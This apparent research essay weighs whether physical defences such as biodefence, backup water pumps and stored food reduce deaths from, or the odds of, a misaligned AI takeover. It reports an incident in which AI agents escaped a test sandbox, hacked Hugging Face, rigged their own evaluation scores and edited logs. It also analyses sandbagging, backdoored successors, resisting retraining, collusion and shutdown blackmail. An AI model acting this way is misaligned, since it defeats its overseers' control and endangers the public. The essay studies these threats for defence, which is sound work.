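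The same analysis argues that an attacker needs to win in only one domain if that is enough for a takeover. Perfectly secure pump controls don't help if the AI blackmails their operator. This is a good objection to relying on secure software alone, but a weaker one to generators and stored food, which are useful even after other defences have failed.

Timing may be a bigger problem for Buterin, who says his arguments are more compelling the longer superintelligence takes to build. Utilities often keep control equipment for decades, and a proof about new software doesn't protect the old software still running. In November 2026 Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If he is roughly right, an attack could come long before most utilities have replaced their controllers.

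### What happened in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the result is better evidence about weakly defended networks than about well-defended ones.

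In July, AI agents broke into real networks at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, which draws on OpenAI's August investigation, most of the activity came from agents running on an internal prototype. They communicated through unauthorised channels, escaped the test environment, and used exposed Hugging Face credentials and further flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers. They gained complete control of one server.

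Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, an early account, describes the use of a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the people who would have to fix it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and publicly acknowledged its involvement on 21 July.

In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said the agents had found that cheating was the fastest way to finish their tasks and that evaluators would penalise any cheating they noticed, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they had taken over parts of OpenAI's internal system and were giving themselves high scores. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) adds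 that they manipulated records, which suggests that defenders shouldn't rely on logs an intruder can edit.

The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail. OpenAI has far more security expertise than a typical water company, and it knew it was testing models that were good at hacking. But the break-in doesn't test Buterin's long-run claim, which is about software that developers have already checked with tools as good as the attacker's.

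OpenAI said that the incident didn't affect its customers' data or the availability of its services. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano said that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", but that the same failures in very powerful AI systems might cause irreversible ones. According to El Diario de Sonora, he said in the lectures that AIs might come to see people as their biggest obstacle, and would then prefer that someone had hacked everything people rely on, or that fewer people were paying attention.

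If he is right, an AI might cause blackouts mainly to keep people busy, and the deaths would be a side effect. Backup power and water would then save lives and also let officials concentrate on stopping the AI, because they wouldn't have to find water for millions of people.

The Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan sees the incident as much less ominous. When Mounk asked him about it in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called existential risk from AI "made-up" and compared it to the chance that aliens might land tomorrow. Even if Kaplan is right, backup pumps would save lives after hurricanes and attacks by human hackers.

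### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them everywhere

AI is also finding flaws for defenders. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that AI can find and patch flaws automatically. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted.

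In October 2026, a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 reward for it, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #190*). This fits Buterin's prediction that defenders will find flaws with the same tools as attackers, but a criminal group could have built the same attack and used it.

Defenders also have to install the fix. Later that month, news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, leaked a day before the fix was available. Zvi, in *AI #191*, thought it had probably doomed many little-used websites permanently. Small water companies may also have old software and nobody whose main job is to update it. Nouri argues that small utilities and local governments need tested tools and clear instructions.

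Rushing the repairs can cause failures too. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that explanations for outages in November 2026 included AI overloading a system and an urgent patch crashing one. A bad update to a pump controller could cut off a city's water without any attack, so utilities should test updates on a few sites and keep manual controls ready.

Nouri would also put defensive AI inside the control systems. A model trained on a grid's normal behaviour could detect unusual voltages or hidden code at a substation before they damaged equipment. This seems useful against human hackers, but it might backfire against misaligned AI because it puts an AI inside the controls. Nouri says defenders must protect these models from tampering, but that doesn't help if the models themselves are misaligned. A mechanical valve that can't open beyond a safe limit doesn't have this weakness.

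People also have to recognise an attack before they can respond to it. Christiano warned in his second lecture that an AI could create confusion about what was happening while a government tried to shut it down. He said people might not know whether to blame AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

It can be hard to tell whether an outage is an attack. During the outages of November 2026, the US aviation regulator had a disruption linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a problem with network capacity. IBTimes UK reports that officials and companies found no evidence of malicious AI. The US homeland security secretary said he was 98 percent certain that these weren't cyberattacks, but he also repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence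 could be responsible. After a real attack, it might take days to agree on the cause, so local engineers should have permission to disconnect equipment and run it by hand without waiting for an explanation.

### Would an AI wreck systems that its own computers need?

If an AI shut down the whole grid while its computers still needed grid power, its data centres would stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. This dependence gives people some protection against total destruction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. IBTimes UK reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI running on such a network would have reason to keep most of those computers working.

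An AI that controlled the grid could keep supplying its data centres while disconnecting cities. In his second Hinton Lecture, Christiano said that increasingly powerful AI could commandeer robots and other real-world infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Seizing the grid would usually serve an AI better than wrecking it, and would let it threaten whole cities.

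Some AIs might attack the grid anyway. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes a "blitz" in which an AI that expects deletion, or is overconfident, attacks power, finance and communications to create chaos. Two AIs at war might attack each other's electricity supply. Once an AI had its own power stations and robots to maintain them, it would have little reason to spare the public grid.

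These differences suggest that each system needs a different kind of hardening:

| System | Does the AI need it? | What to harden first |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | No | Generators, fuel and hand controls for pumps |
| Food and medicine | Only to keep useful workers alive | Local stocks and fuel for deliveries |
| Local power lines | Only those that supply its computers | Power islands for waterworks and clinics |
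| National grid | Yes, until it has its own supply | Controls that an AI can't use to cut off cities |
| Data centres and their networks | Yes | Ways for people to switch them off |

Water should probably come first. People die within days without it, an AI has no reason of its own to keep it flowing, and backup pumps could work even if defenders lost control of the software. Food is less urgent where people have a few weeks' supplies at home, but more important if deliveries stop for months. Secure grid controls could protect far more people at once than local measures, though they would take longer to install and might contain a flaw that a superintelligence could find.

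A more reliable power supply for data centres could also protect a hostile AI. After a blackout, a grid operator could reconnect waterworks and hospitals first and large data centres last. That would save lives whatever caused the blackout, and it might keep a hostile AI offline for longer.

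## How cheaply a superintelligence could get round the defences

Filters, food stores and hand-operated pumps make people harder to kill, but an AI might get round them by using a different weapon, taking over the defences, or persuading people not to build or use them. Each of these would take time and resources, and people might discover what the AI was doing. The time, resources and risk of discovery would probably fall steeply as AI became more capable, so a defence that delayed one AI by a year might delay a much stronger one by a few days.

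### Three levels of capability

An expert-level AI can do roughly what a team of skilled scientists, hackers and fraudsters could do. The strongest AI at this level is top-expert-dominating AI (TED AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even TED AI can't make much by itself, so it has to buy materials, get people to do physical work by paying or tricking them, and hide the money. If a defence ruined its plan, it would have to do much of this again.

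A superintelligence without its own industry could think of other ways round the defences in days, and it would be much better at deceiving the people it needed. But it would still have to wait for laboratories and factories that people run.

A superintelligence with robots and factories could build whatever it designed. By then it might also control the police and the army, so it might not matter if people found out.

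The table gives rough guesses at the resources each AI would need if a defence spoiled its best plan. Nobody has measured these amounts.

| AI | Time | Resources | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert level | Months to years | Money, materials and many human helpers | High |
| Superintelligence without industry | Weeks to months | Fewer helpers, most of whom it has deceived | Lower, but still a reason for caution |
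| Superintelligence with industry | Days to weeks | A tiny share of its output | Hardly matters |

For weaker AIs, the most important effect of the defences may be a greater risk of discovery. Suppose people have a 5 percent chance each month of catching an expert-level AI that is secretly preparing an attack. Their chance of catching it within a year would be 46 percent, rising to 71 percent if biodefence forced it to spend a second year on a different plan. Suppose a superintelligence needs six months at a risk of 1 percent a month, and switching plans adds three months. Its risk would rise only from about 6 percent to 9 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same defence could be a serious obstacle to an expert-level AI and only a nuisance to a superintelligence.

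People couldn't make up the difference by outspending an AI that had its own industry. Snyder-Beattie estimated that masks for everyone on Earth would cost up to $100 billion. Today's world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so an AI running one as large could spend $100 billion on other weapons using less than nine hours' output.

### Other weapons and an unliveable planet

Biodefence doesn't protect against non-biological weapons, such as the mosquito-sized killer drones that *AI 2027* forecasts from 2029. Vitalik Buterin says his argument about pandemics doesn't cover these drones, but he doubts they could give an AI a sudden, clean victory, and he finds it easier to see how people could defend themselves with similar technology. That defence depends on who has the factories. An expert-level AI would struggle to build millions of drones without anyone noticing, but an AI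 that already ran a robot economy could build them openly.

An AI without factories might instead use weapons and infrastructure that already exist. The "blitz" in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* includes cyberattacks, blackmail and attempts to get known pathogens made. If defences blocked one of these attacks, switching to another might take much less time than building something new. But the AI's options would be easier to predict, so people could prepare for them.

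Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general objection in Kokotajlo's thread about Buterin's essay. Buterin accepts most of the *AI 2027* story but argues that pandemics, hacking and persuasion would each work less well than it assumes. Demski replied that a superintelligence would probably use a better method than any specific plan people can think of, in which case showing that three known methods are unreliable would prove very little.

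This is a good objection to any defence that stops only one weapon. It has less force against stored food or a sealed room with its own air supply, because these help against many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has imagined. An unknown weapon also has to reach people, and somebody or something has to build it, which could take an expert-level AI years. Another commenter in the thread suspected that arguments about particular weapons are really about how much smarter than people a superintelligence would be. This seems true of much of the exchange, but it leaves out manufacturing, which intelligence alone doesn't provide.

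A superintelligence with industry could kill people without a weapon. It could change the climate, use up the oxygen or cover the farmland until the Earth no longer supported them, which neither of the weaker AIs could do. This would probably be slower than an attack and everyone could see it happening, but they could do little about it if the AI already held all the power.

### Buterin's three preconditions

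Buterin says his defences would succeed only if physical security is controlled locally, the leading AI can't hack the defences all at once, and the AI doesn't control the supply of information.

He thinks the first condition could go either way. Policing is national in some countries and local in others, and all of them may have to reorganise because of AI. Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir, an American company that sells data software to police forces and armies, or they could choose a mixture of local and open-source technology. He says many pessimists consider the other two conditions hopeless. He disagrees because he expects computer security to favour defenders in the long run and thinks people could learn to resist persuasion.

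Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in Kokotajlo's thread, doubted that local police would be enough, because police AI probably couldn't resist the AI that ran the national army. He thought a government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. But all the systems could be misaligned, and they might then work together against people.

The three conditions also have to hold at the same time. If each had an independent 60 percent chance, all three would hold only 22 percent of the time. They probably aren't independent, because an AI far ahead of all the others would be likely to break all three. This could raise the chance that they all hold above 22 percent, but it also means that all three depend on the size of the lead. Buterin seems to agree, writing that defence is unrealistic precisely when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody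 else keeps up.

### Would an AI build the defences that could stop it?

*AI 2027* depicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a world with such medicine should also have tiny air filters inside people's noses and lungs, and wearable devices that make and inject treatments for new infections. But in that scenario, AIs do nearly all the research.

Demski pointed out in Kokotajlo's thread that all these defences would therefore come from AI, and that the best AIs would be on the same side. Those AIs could fail to produce a defence that would block the takeover, or produce a bad version of it. He didn't think hundreds of leading companies instead of a few would necessarily solve this, because the companies would all train AIs on similar data with similar methods. Some AIs already behave like others because of what got into their training data.

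Kokotajlo agreed that the wearable devices would be likely if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. But he thought the first superintelligences might all be misaligned, and might use their lead to arrange mergers or drive rival companies out of business. That would leave nobody else to develop the devices.

Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI progress could change the world, asked whether an AI could hold back research without being caught. People might notice that it had missed an idea it should have had. They could then train it not to hold back research, which might also remove its misalignment.

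Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily avoid suspicion, and he compared it to OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentrations of power, he wrote, they would be developing better ways to govern companies and lobbying to make them compulsory. They weren't, but few people took this as proof of bad intentions, because there was no consensus that they obviously should. A misaligned AI could similarly fund many impressive defence projects and leave out the ones that would stop it.

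Davidson then suggested that the company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI against such omissions. He admitted that the company in the story probably wouldn't make this much effort, and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

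Finnveden and Kokotajlo were partly imagining different companies. Finnveden argued that if everyone at the company wanted the defences, the pressure on the AI would be more like the US government and most of civil society pressing OpenAI than like a few charities doing so. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few junior employees who didn't. Davidson's test therefore seems useful mainly if the people in charge are already suspicious.

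It would also work much better on an expert-level AI than on a superintelligence. Human experts can't notice a missing defence that none of them could have thought of. And a superintelligence could list all 50 good ideas and then do poor work on the two that mattered.

But people don't need an AI to think of respirators, air filters or stored grain, and engineers can test filters with instruments that have existed for decades. Sabotage is a serious threat to Buterin's wearable devices, which only a very advanced AI could design, but a much smaller threat to a warehouse of masks that people tested and sealed before the AI existed. The AI could still seize the warehouse, but it would need guards, robots or officials who did what it wanted. Many small stores would be harder to seize than one national stockpile.

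### Persuading people not to defend themselves

An AI wouldn't have to defeat the defences if nobody wanted them. Buterin imagines it convincing people that they don't need to protect themselves against AI, and that anyone who tries is a criminal. To counter this, he proposes that people get their information from many different places and use AI assistants that run on their own devices and act in their interests. He gives the example of Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a user's phone for scams and rumours.

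He accepts that a person alone would have little chance against a superintelligent persuader, but he hopes that a person helped by a slightly less intelligent AI would do better. Giving everyone such an assistant within a few years would be very hard, but he thinks it might be enough to give one to politicians, civil servants and some programmers, because everything important in *AI 2027* happens within a single election cycle.

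Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the race ending has an assistant like this to give them. People in that story never learn how to make AIs loyal to anyone. The only other company with an AI nearly as good is Chinese, its AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway.

Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read the essay, asked in the same thread why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. He thought that if defence naturally kept up with attack, such an AI should have existed beforehand. He added that even COVID-19 hadn't led to massive investment in fast defences. One missing product is weak evidence of what people would build in an emergency. But the point about COVID-19 suggests that if people aren't building defences anyway, an AI may not need to be very persuasive to stop them, since it only has to avoid giving them a reason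 to start.

An AI could also talk people out of some defences more easily than others. A mask works only if its owner decides to wear it every day, whereas a ventilation system that always runs works even if the people in the building think the danger is a hoax. An AI could still persuade the building's owner to switch the system off to save money. An expert-level AI might be able to persuade people through ordinary advertising and lobbying, so persuasion may be the easiest way round the defences for an AI that has no factories.

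### Is a six-month lag fatal?

Buterin expects the world's second-strongest AI to help defend people. Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could stop any particular attack, including one with biological weapons, if it prepared carefully. But he thought power would probably be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. Even if one did, he feared an AI six months behind would lose, because the leader might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations.

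He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expected aligning it to delay a company by more than three months.

Davidson thought a six-month lag seemed fine, because it would take years to build physical infrastructure on a large scale and years to carry out a takeover. A simple model by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein helps with this disagreement. They ask whether one superintelligence would defeat all the others or several would survive. In the model, the leading AI wins if

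A < L + D

- A is the time it needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- L is how far the second AI lags behind it.
- D is the time the second AI needs to plan and set up a defence.

Suppose L is six months. If an attack takes 36 months and a defence takes 24, the defence is ready after 30 months and the second AI survives. If the defence also takes 36 months, it is ready after 42 months, which is too late. Slow construction therefore helps the defenders only if it slows the attack by at least six months more than it slows the defence, and Davidson's reply doesn't show that it would.

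Preparations made before either AI exists could determine whether the second AI is ready in time to counter an attack. If people already had masks and filters, it might need 12 months instead of 36, and would then be in time to counter any attack that took more than 18 months.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give an example in which the lag is probably months but an attack and a defence each take days. Their illustrative probabilities give at least a 92 percent chance that one AI defeats the other, which is close to what Kokotajlo fears. But in the model an attack always succeeds if the defence isn't finished and always fails if it is. There is only one attack, and the AIs can't bargain. If an attack could partly succeed, a six-month lag would be a handicap but might not be fatal. The model also leaves out people, who could die in large numbers in a war that the second AI survived.

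Kokotajlo conceded that a messy war was plausible, but he thought the AI would be more skilled and in a stronger position than its opponents once its company and the US government trusted it. A long war would give defenders more time to catch up, but also give the AI more time to try other weapons.

### Would the other AIs help people?

The second-strongest AI is useful to people only if it takes their side. Finnveden expected that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one opposing them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won. Davidson asked why they would all choose each other. He thought one group of AIs could gain by reporting the others to people. He also thought people could make more credible promises, because they have courts and laws they are committed to upholding, while AIs planning to break the law would find it harder to trust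 one another.

Finnveden supported offering deals to AIs but didn't think it would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if people could avoid one by credibly promising AIs a large share of all future resources, he thought the chance that they would do so was below 50 percent. He also thought that once AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't tell which ones were misaligned when the AIs accused each other. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals and that people might well not be. But he pointed out that a few people could make an offer without everyone's agreement, and that some AIs might be satisfied with a small share.

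The disagreement matters less for an expert-level AI, because people could probably check its accusations and evidence. Finnveden's worry seems stronger for superintelligences. If an AI accused a rival AI of sabotaging a country's air filters, officials could test the filters, but if it said the rival's design for a new vaccine contained a hidden flaw, they might have nobody to ask except another AI.

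### Does an attacker need to win in only one domain?

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which the Existential Risk Observatory published in July 2025, considers a defence made of several imperfect layers. People often compare this to slices of Swiss cheese, because each slice has holes that the next may cover. The paper then states a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in any one domain where winning is sufficient for a takeover. It rates biology as strongly favourable to attackers and the balance in persuasion as unclear.

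The theorem is true, but mainly because of the word "sufficient". It doesn't identify which domains are sufficient, and according to the analysis, it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any one of them. Killing most people with a pandemic might not be enough for an AI that needed people to run its power stations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten routes to a takeover, each guarded by three layers of defence, and that each layer independently stops 70 percent of attacks. An attack on one route gets past all three layers 2.7 percent of the time. If the AI can try all ten routes, it has about a 24 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If it captures one layer that guards every route, such as a shared monitoring system, that chance rises to about 61 percent.

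If people would shut the AI down after one failed attack, it gets one try instead of ten, and its chance of success is 2.7 percent, or 9 percent if it has captured the monitoring system. This is a reason to expect an expert-level AI to be careful. A superintelligence might avoid failure altogether by finding out which routes were open before it attacked.

Each route also consists of many steps, and people may notice any of them. The same analysis includes a story about LogiCore-7, a logistics AI that has passed its company's safety tests despite a hidden goal of controlling its network. It secretly copies itself and breaks into the control systems of warehouses. Separate security and monitoring systems detect unusual traffic and computing use, and people isolate it before it can go further. The story shows that an attacker who needs only one route may still have to get every step of that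 route right. It isn't evidence that layered defences would work, because it is invented and the defenders do everything right.

The claim is also about takeover, which needn't be deadly. If an AI takes over through persuasion alone, the defence against takeover has failed completely, but nobody has died and physical protections such as air filters still work. Defences can make a takeover less deadly by blocking only the deadly routes to power, or making them less useful, while the AI still needs them. They fail if even one deadly route stays easy and clearly better than the peaceful ones.

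### Does the strongest AI have the least reason to kill?

An AI that could get round the defences with almost no effort could probably also take power without killing anyone. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to gain the most from killing. If both claims are right, the defences would affect the choices of weaker AIs, but whether a superintelligence with industry killed people would depend on its motives.

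The table tests this with invented chances of taking power.

| AI | Without killing | By killing, no defences | By killing, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert level | 40% | 70% | 35% |
| Superintelligence without industry | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| Superintelligence with industry | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.989% |

Suppose an AI would give up four percentage points to avoid killing people. The expert-level AI and the superintelligence without industry would then kill people only if there were no defences. The superintelligence with industry would spare them either way, because killing them would gain it less than a tenth of a point.

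An AI that doesn't care about people at all has no reluctance to kill them, so it picks the plan with the best chance of success, even if the advantage is tiny. The defences still stop the expert-level AI from killing, but they no longer stop the superintelligence without industry. The superintelligence with industry also kills people, for an advantage of 0.09 points.

The argument works in this example, but it shows only that the defences stop mattering at the highest level, not that people survive there. The gain might also never quite reach zero, because of the rival superintelligence Soares worries about in *But why would the AI kill us?*.

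The argument also assumes that the AI waits to attack until it is strong. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may not wait, especially if it can't ensure that its successor shares its goals. If it attacked while it was weaker, defences could still save many lives.

A superintelligence that could easily defeat people might still have only a 50 percent chance of winning a war against another superintelligence. If people were running its rival's power stations, killing them could improve its chances a lot. The defences would then have to withstand an AI with both a strong reason to kill and the factories to do it. And if Levin is right that a superintelligence might act irrationally, it could kill everyone even if it gained nothing by doing so.

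### Deaths from industrial expansion

The argument fails most clearly for deaths caused by industrial expansion, because they depend little on whether the AI has a reason to kill. An AI that doesn't care about people will kill them to win power only if it gains something by doing so. But if its factories and power plants are making the planet unliveable, people will die unless it makes an effort to save them. A stronger AI has less need to kill people to win, but it can also expand faster and do more damage.

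The outcome here still depends on the AI's motives, as the argument predicts. But for people to survive, the AI must want them alive at least slightly, rather than just have nothing to gain from their deaths. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as computer copies might take about a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. An AI that cared just enough to make the copies might scan everyone's brain and use the planet for something else, which he would count as death unless people accepted it.

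Even an AI that didn't want to expand might not save people. Greenblatt notes that if several AIs hold some power and only some of them want fast industrial growth, the growth goes ahead unless the AIs coordinate or the others fight to stop it. People would then survive for long only if an AI that wanted them alive sheltered them or restrained the other AIs.

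## Whether the same defences make a takeover less likely

Biodefence might stop an AI from gaining the power to build factories that boil the oceans, though it couldn't stop the factories once they were built. Suppose a misaligned AI could take over next month by releasing a pathogen, unless people had masks and clean air. With those defences in place, the AI would have to find another plan or wait until it is more capable. While it waits, people might discover that it is misaligned, or get better at building AIs that do what their developers intend. Its developers might also replace it with a newer model that has different goals.

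### What people gain from a delay

In an invented example, a misaligned AI has a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacks now. If it waits a year, people have a 20 percent chance of catching it. If they don't, the next model has a 40 percent chance of sharing its goals, and a model that did would have a 95 percent chance of winning. Waiting therefore gives the AI's goals a 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 30 percent, chance of winning, so it attacks now. If biodefence cuts the immediate attack's chance of success to 20 percent, the AI waits.

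Biodefence may make people no safer from takeover. The next model might have different goals from the old one and still be misaligned. Suppose this happens 30 percent of the time, which brings the share of next models that are dangerous to 70 percent. The chance of a takeover is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 53 percent, slightly more than the 50 percent without biodefence. This assumes that a failed early attack would have led people to fix the problem, a warning they don't get with biodefence. But if they used the year to raise their chance of catching the AI to 40 percent, the chance of a takeover would fall to 40 percent. Biodefence would save lives in either case, because the early attack would have killed many people even if it failed.

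The length of the delay depends on how fast AI improves. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, expects AIs to go from broadly better than people to wildly better within a few months. Someone else who worked on *AI 2027* replied that getting from TED AI, which matches the best human experts at nearly everything, to superintelligence would probably take a year or slightly more. Another commenter suspected that a chip shortage could stretch this to several years.

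Larsen gives about a 30 percent chance that deliberately slowing AI development for a few months would avoid a takeover, while the *AI 2027* colleague gives about 65 percent. A delayed attack would probably help less than a deliberate slowdown, because development would continue at full speed and people might not know they were in danger.

### Larsen's estimate

Larsen asked how much existential risk would disappear if people were completely safe from biological catastrophes, including those that AIs cause. Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future, so it includes takeovers that leave people alive. He multiplied three guesses:

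- **1/4** is the share of the risk that would disappear if no AI could take over before TED AI exists.
- **1/3** is the share of those early takeovers that would use biological weapons.
- **70 percent** is his probability of an AI takeover.

The product is 5.8 percent, which he rounds to 6. He raises this to 8 percent because some later AIs might also rely on biological weapons. Perfect protection would therefore remove about a ninth of the takeover risk he estimates. On the same figures, halving biological risk, as Snyder-Beattie hopes to do, might remove 4 percentage points.

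Larsen calls all these numbers rough and expects to change them substantially after more debate. He also finds it unclear what counts as a biological catastrophe, since an AI could release a pathogen and then send drones into the shelters. Protecting people only against the pathogen might not prevent that takeover.

### Why an AI might not be able to wait

Larsen's estimate relies on some AIs having to attack early because they can't trust the AIs that will replace them. Successor alignment is an AI's own problem of making sure that the smarter AI it helps to build shares its goals. He considers three cases and gives them odds of 1:1:3:

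- The successors share the AI's goals, either by default or because this is fairly easy to arrange (20 percent).
- The successors have different goals, but the AIs agree to pursue a mixture of both, which he calls a values handshake (20 percent).
- The successors have different goals and there is no such agreement (60 percent).

These odds are for misaligned AIs when AI research becomes fully automated. Larsen counts research as fully automated once removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would. He expects the third case to become less likely as AIs get smarter.

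An AI in the third case has the most reason to hurry, but Larsen still thinks only about a quarter of the risk depends on takeovers before TED AI. The AI might protect its position in other ways, such as resisting training that would change its goals, or hiding a backdoor in its successor that lets it take control later. It might also not realise that its successor has different goals, and so see no reason to rush. Larsen compares such an AI to Agent-3, one of the AIs in *AI 2027*.

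Biodefence would therefore matter most against AIs that are short of time, which are also the hardest to deter.

### How hard is successor alignment?

One commenter guessed that aligning their successors would be much easier for AIs than aligning AI is for people. Someone replied that it probably would be easier, but that the AI would have to solve the problem in secret. If people noticed the solution, they could use it to align their own AIs, or shut the misaligned AI down. The person who replied expected secrecy to be hard for AIs while people were still doing much of the work and supervising them reasonably well.

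The first commenter thought the AI's solution might be useless to people. For example, the AI could continue its own training, or make another version of itself with one setting changed. People might not stop it, because AI companies already plan to have AIs build smarter AIs. The commenter's objection seems strong, because an AI that starts from a copy of itself already has the goals it wants to preserve, while people have to put the right goals in.

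Another commenter tried to calculate the chance that an AI could align its successor by spending more on the problem. The calculation uses R, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work that alignment requires. It assumes that R lies between 1:100 and 10:1, with each tenfold range equally likely. People spend 3 percent of their effort on safety, a ratio of 3:97. If the AI is misaligned, that wasn't enough, so R must be higher. The AI can spend up to half of its effort, a ratio of 1:1, so it succeeds if R is between 3:97 and 1:1:

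log(97/3) ÷ log(10 × 97/3) = 1.51 ÷ 2.51 ≈ 60.2 percent

This arithmetic is correct. The commenter then suggested that a proportional reduction would lower Larsen's 8 percent to 2 or 3 percent, but reducing it by 60.2 percent gives 3.2 percent. The commenter also said that the calculation leaves out other advantages AIs would have.

The bigger problem is double counting, because Larsen already gives a 20 percent chance that an AI's successors share its goals and a 20 percent chance of a values handshake. That leaves 60 percent for the third case. If the first figure rises to 60.2 percent and the other two cases stay in a ratio of 1 to 3, the third case falls to about 30 percent. If Larsen's estimate fell in proportion, it would drop from 8 percent to about 4.

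The result also depends heavily on how much of a company's computing power the AI can use. A supervised AI would find it hard to devote half of it to its own goals. If it could secretly use only 10 percent, the same calculation would give it a 22 percent chance of aligning its successor, close to Larsen's original 20 percent.

### Easier routes than a pandemic

A commenter who liked Larsen's general approach thought an AI would find it easier to take over through politics than with biological weapons. To take over with biological weapons, it would need copies of itself running outside its developers' control, enough time to make the weapon, and human followers to help it rebuild. It would also have to keep those followers alive while governments collapsed, possibly during a nuclear war. To take over politically, it would mostly need its company or government to trust it more than newer models.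 The commenter said two older chatbots, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, had already achieved a small version of this without really trying.

That comparison makes a political takeover sound too easy. Users can be fond of a chatbot without giving it any power over their government. But a biological takeover does need more steps to succeed than a political one, so Larsen's estimate that biological weapons would account for a third of early takeovers may be too high. If the share were a sixth, his product would fall from 5.8 percent to 2.9 percent.

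The same commenter argued that blocking one route to takeover should reduce the total risk by less than that route's share of it, because AIs would try the next best route. Larsen had partly answered this by explaining why some AIs couldn't just wait and improve themselves. But an AI that can't improve itself can still try to take over through politics or robots. Larsen's calculation counts every early biological takeover as prevented, but some of those AIs would switch to another method and still win.

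The table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the two points that Larsen adds for later AIs.

| Assumption | Existential risk averted |
|---|---|
| Larsen's original figures | 5.8 points |
| Half as much risk depends on early takeovers | 2.9 points |
| A sixth of early takeovers use biological weapons | 2.9 points |
| Half of the blocked AIs still win early by another route | 2.9 points |
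| The chance of takeover is 20 percent instead of 70 | 1.7 points |
| All four changes | 0.2 points |

Even a 0.2-point reduction in the chance of a takeover would save about 16 million lives in expectation, if the takeovers it prevented would have killed everyone. But the range is so wide that Larsen's 8 percent seems more useful as an optimistic estimate than as a central one.

The commenter also asked why an AI that could run copies of itself outside its developers' control would bother with a biological weapon. It could instead use hidden copies inside the company to hold back its best work and put backdoors in later models. Several routes to power may begin with the AI escaping supervision. Secure data centres and close monitoring of what runs on them could make all of those routes harder, and so might reduce the chance of a takeover more than biodefence does. These measures would do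 less against an AI that gained power because people trusted it.

### Blackmail

An AI could also threaten to release a pathogen. In the interview with Snyder-Beattie for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin imagined an AI announcing that it had gone rogue and had biological weapons that could kill everyone. He thought this would put it in a very strong negotiating position if people were about to shut it down, though he called the idea speculative. The AI wouldn't have to want anyone dead, and it might not even need a weapon if people believed it had one.

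Defences would make it easier for a government to refuse an AI's demand to be left running. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI has a weapon and would use it, in an attack that would kill half of humanity. Refusing would then kill 5 percent of humanity in expectation. If the AI might take over later, and leaving it running would therefore kill 3 percent in expectation, the government should give in. If defences reduced the attack's death toll to 10 percent of humanity, refusing would kill only 1 percent in expectation, and the government should refuse.

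But 1 percent of humanity is still 80 million people, and governments have given in to far smaller threats. The AI could also threaten a country that had no masks, or set a deadline too short for anyone to hand out masks. Or it could threaten to cut off power to a city, which biodefence wouldn't prevent.

Blackmail would reveal that the AI is misaligned, so an AI that could take over quietly would probably not try it. But if people gave in to blackmail, the AI would gain time to become more capable. Defences that weaken the threat could therefore prevent some takeovers as well as some deaths.

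### Benefits that don't need a takeover

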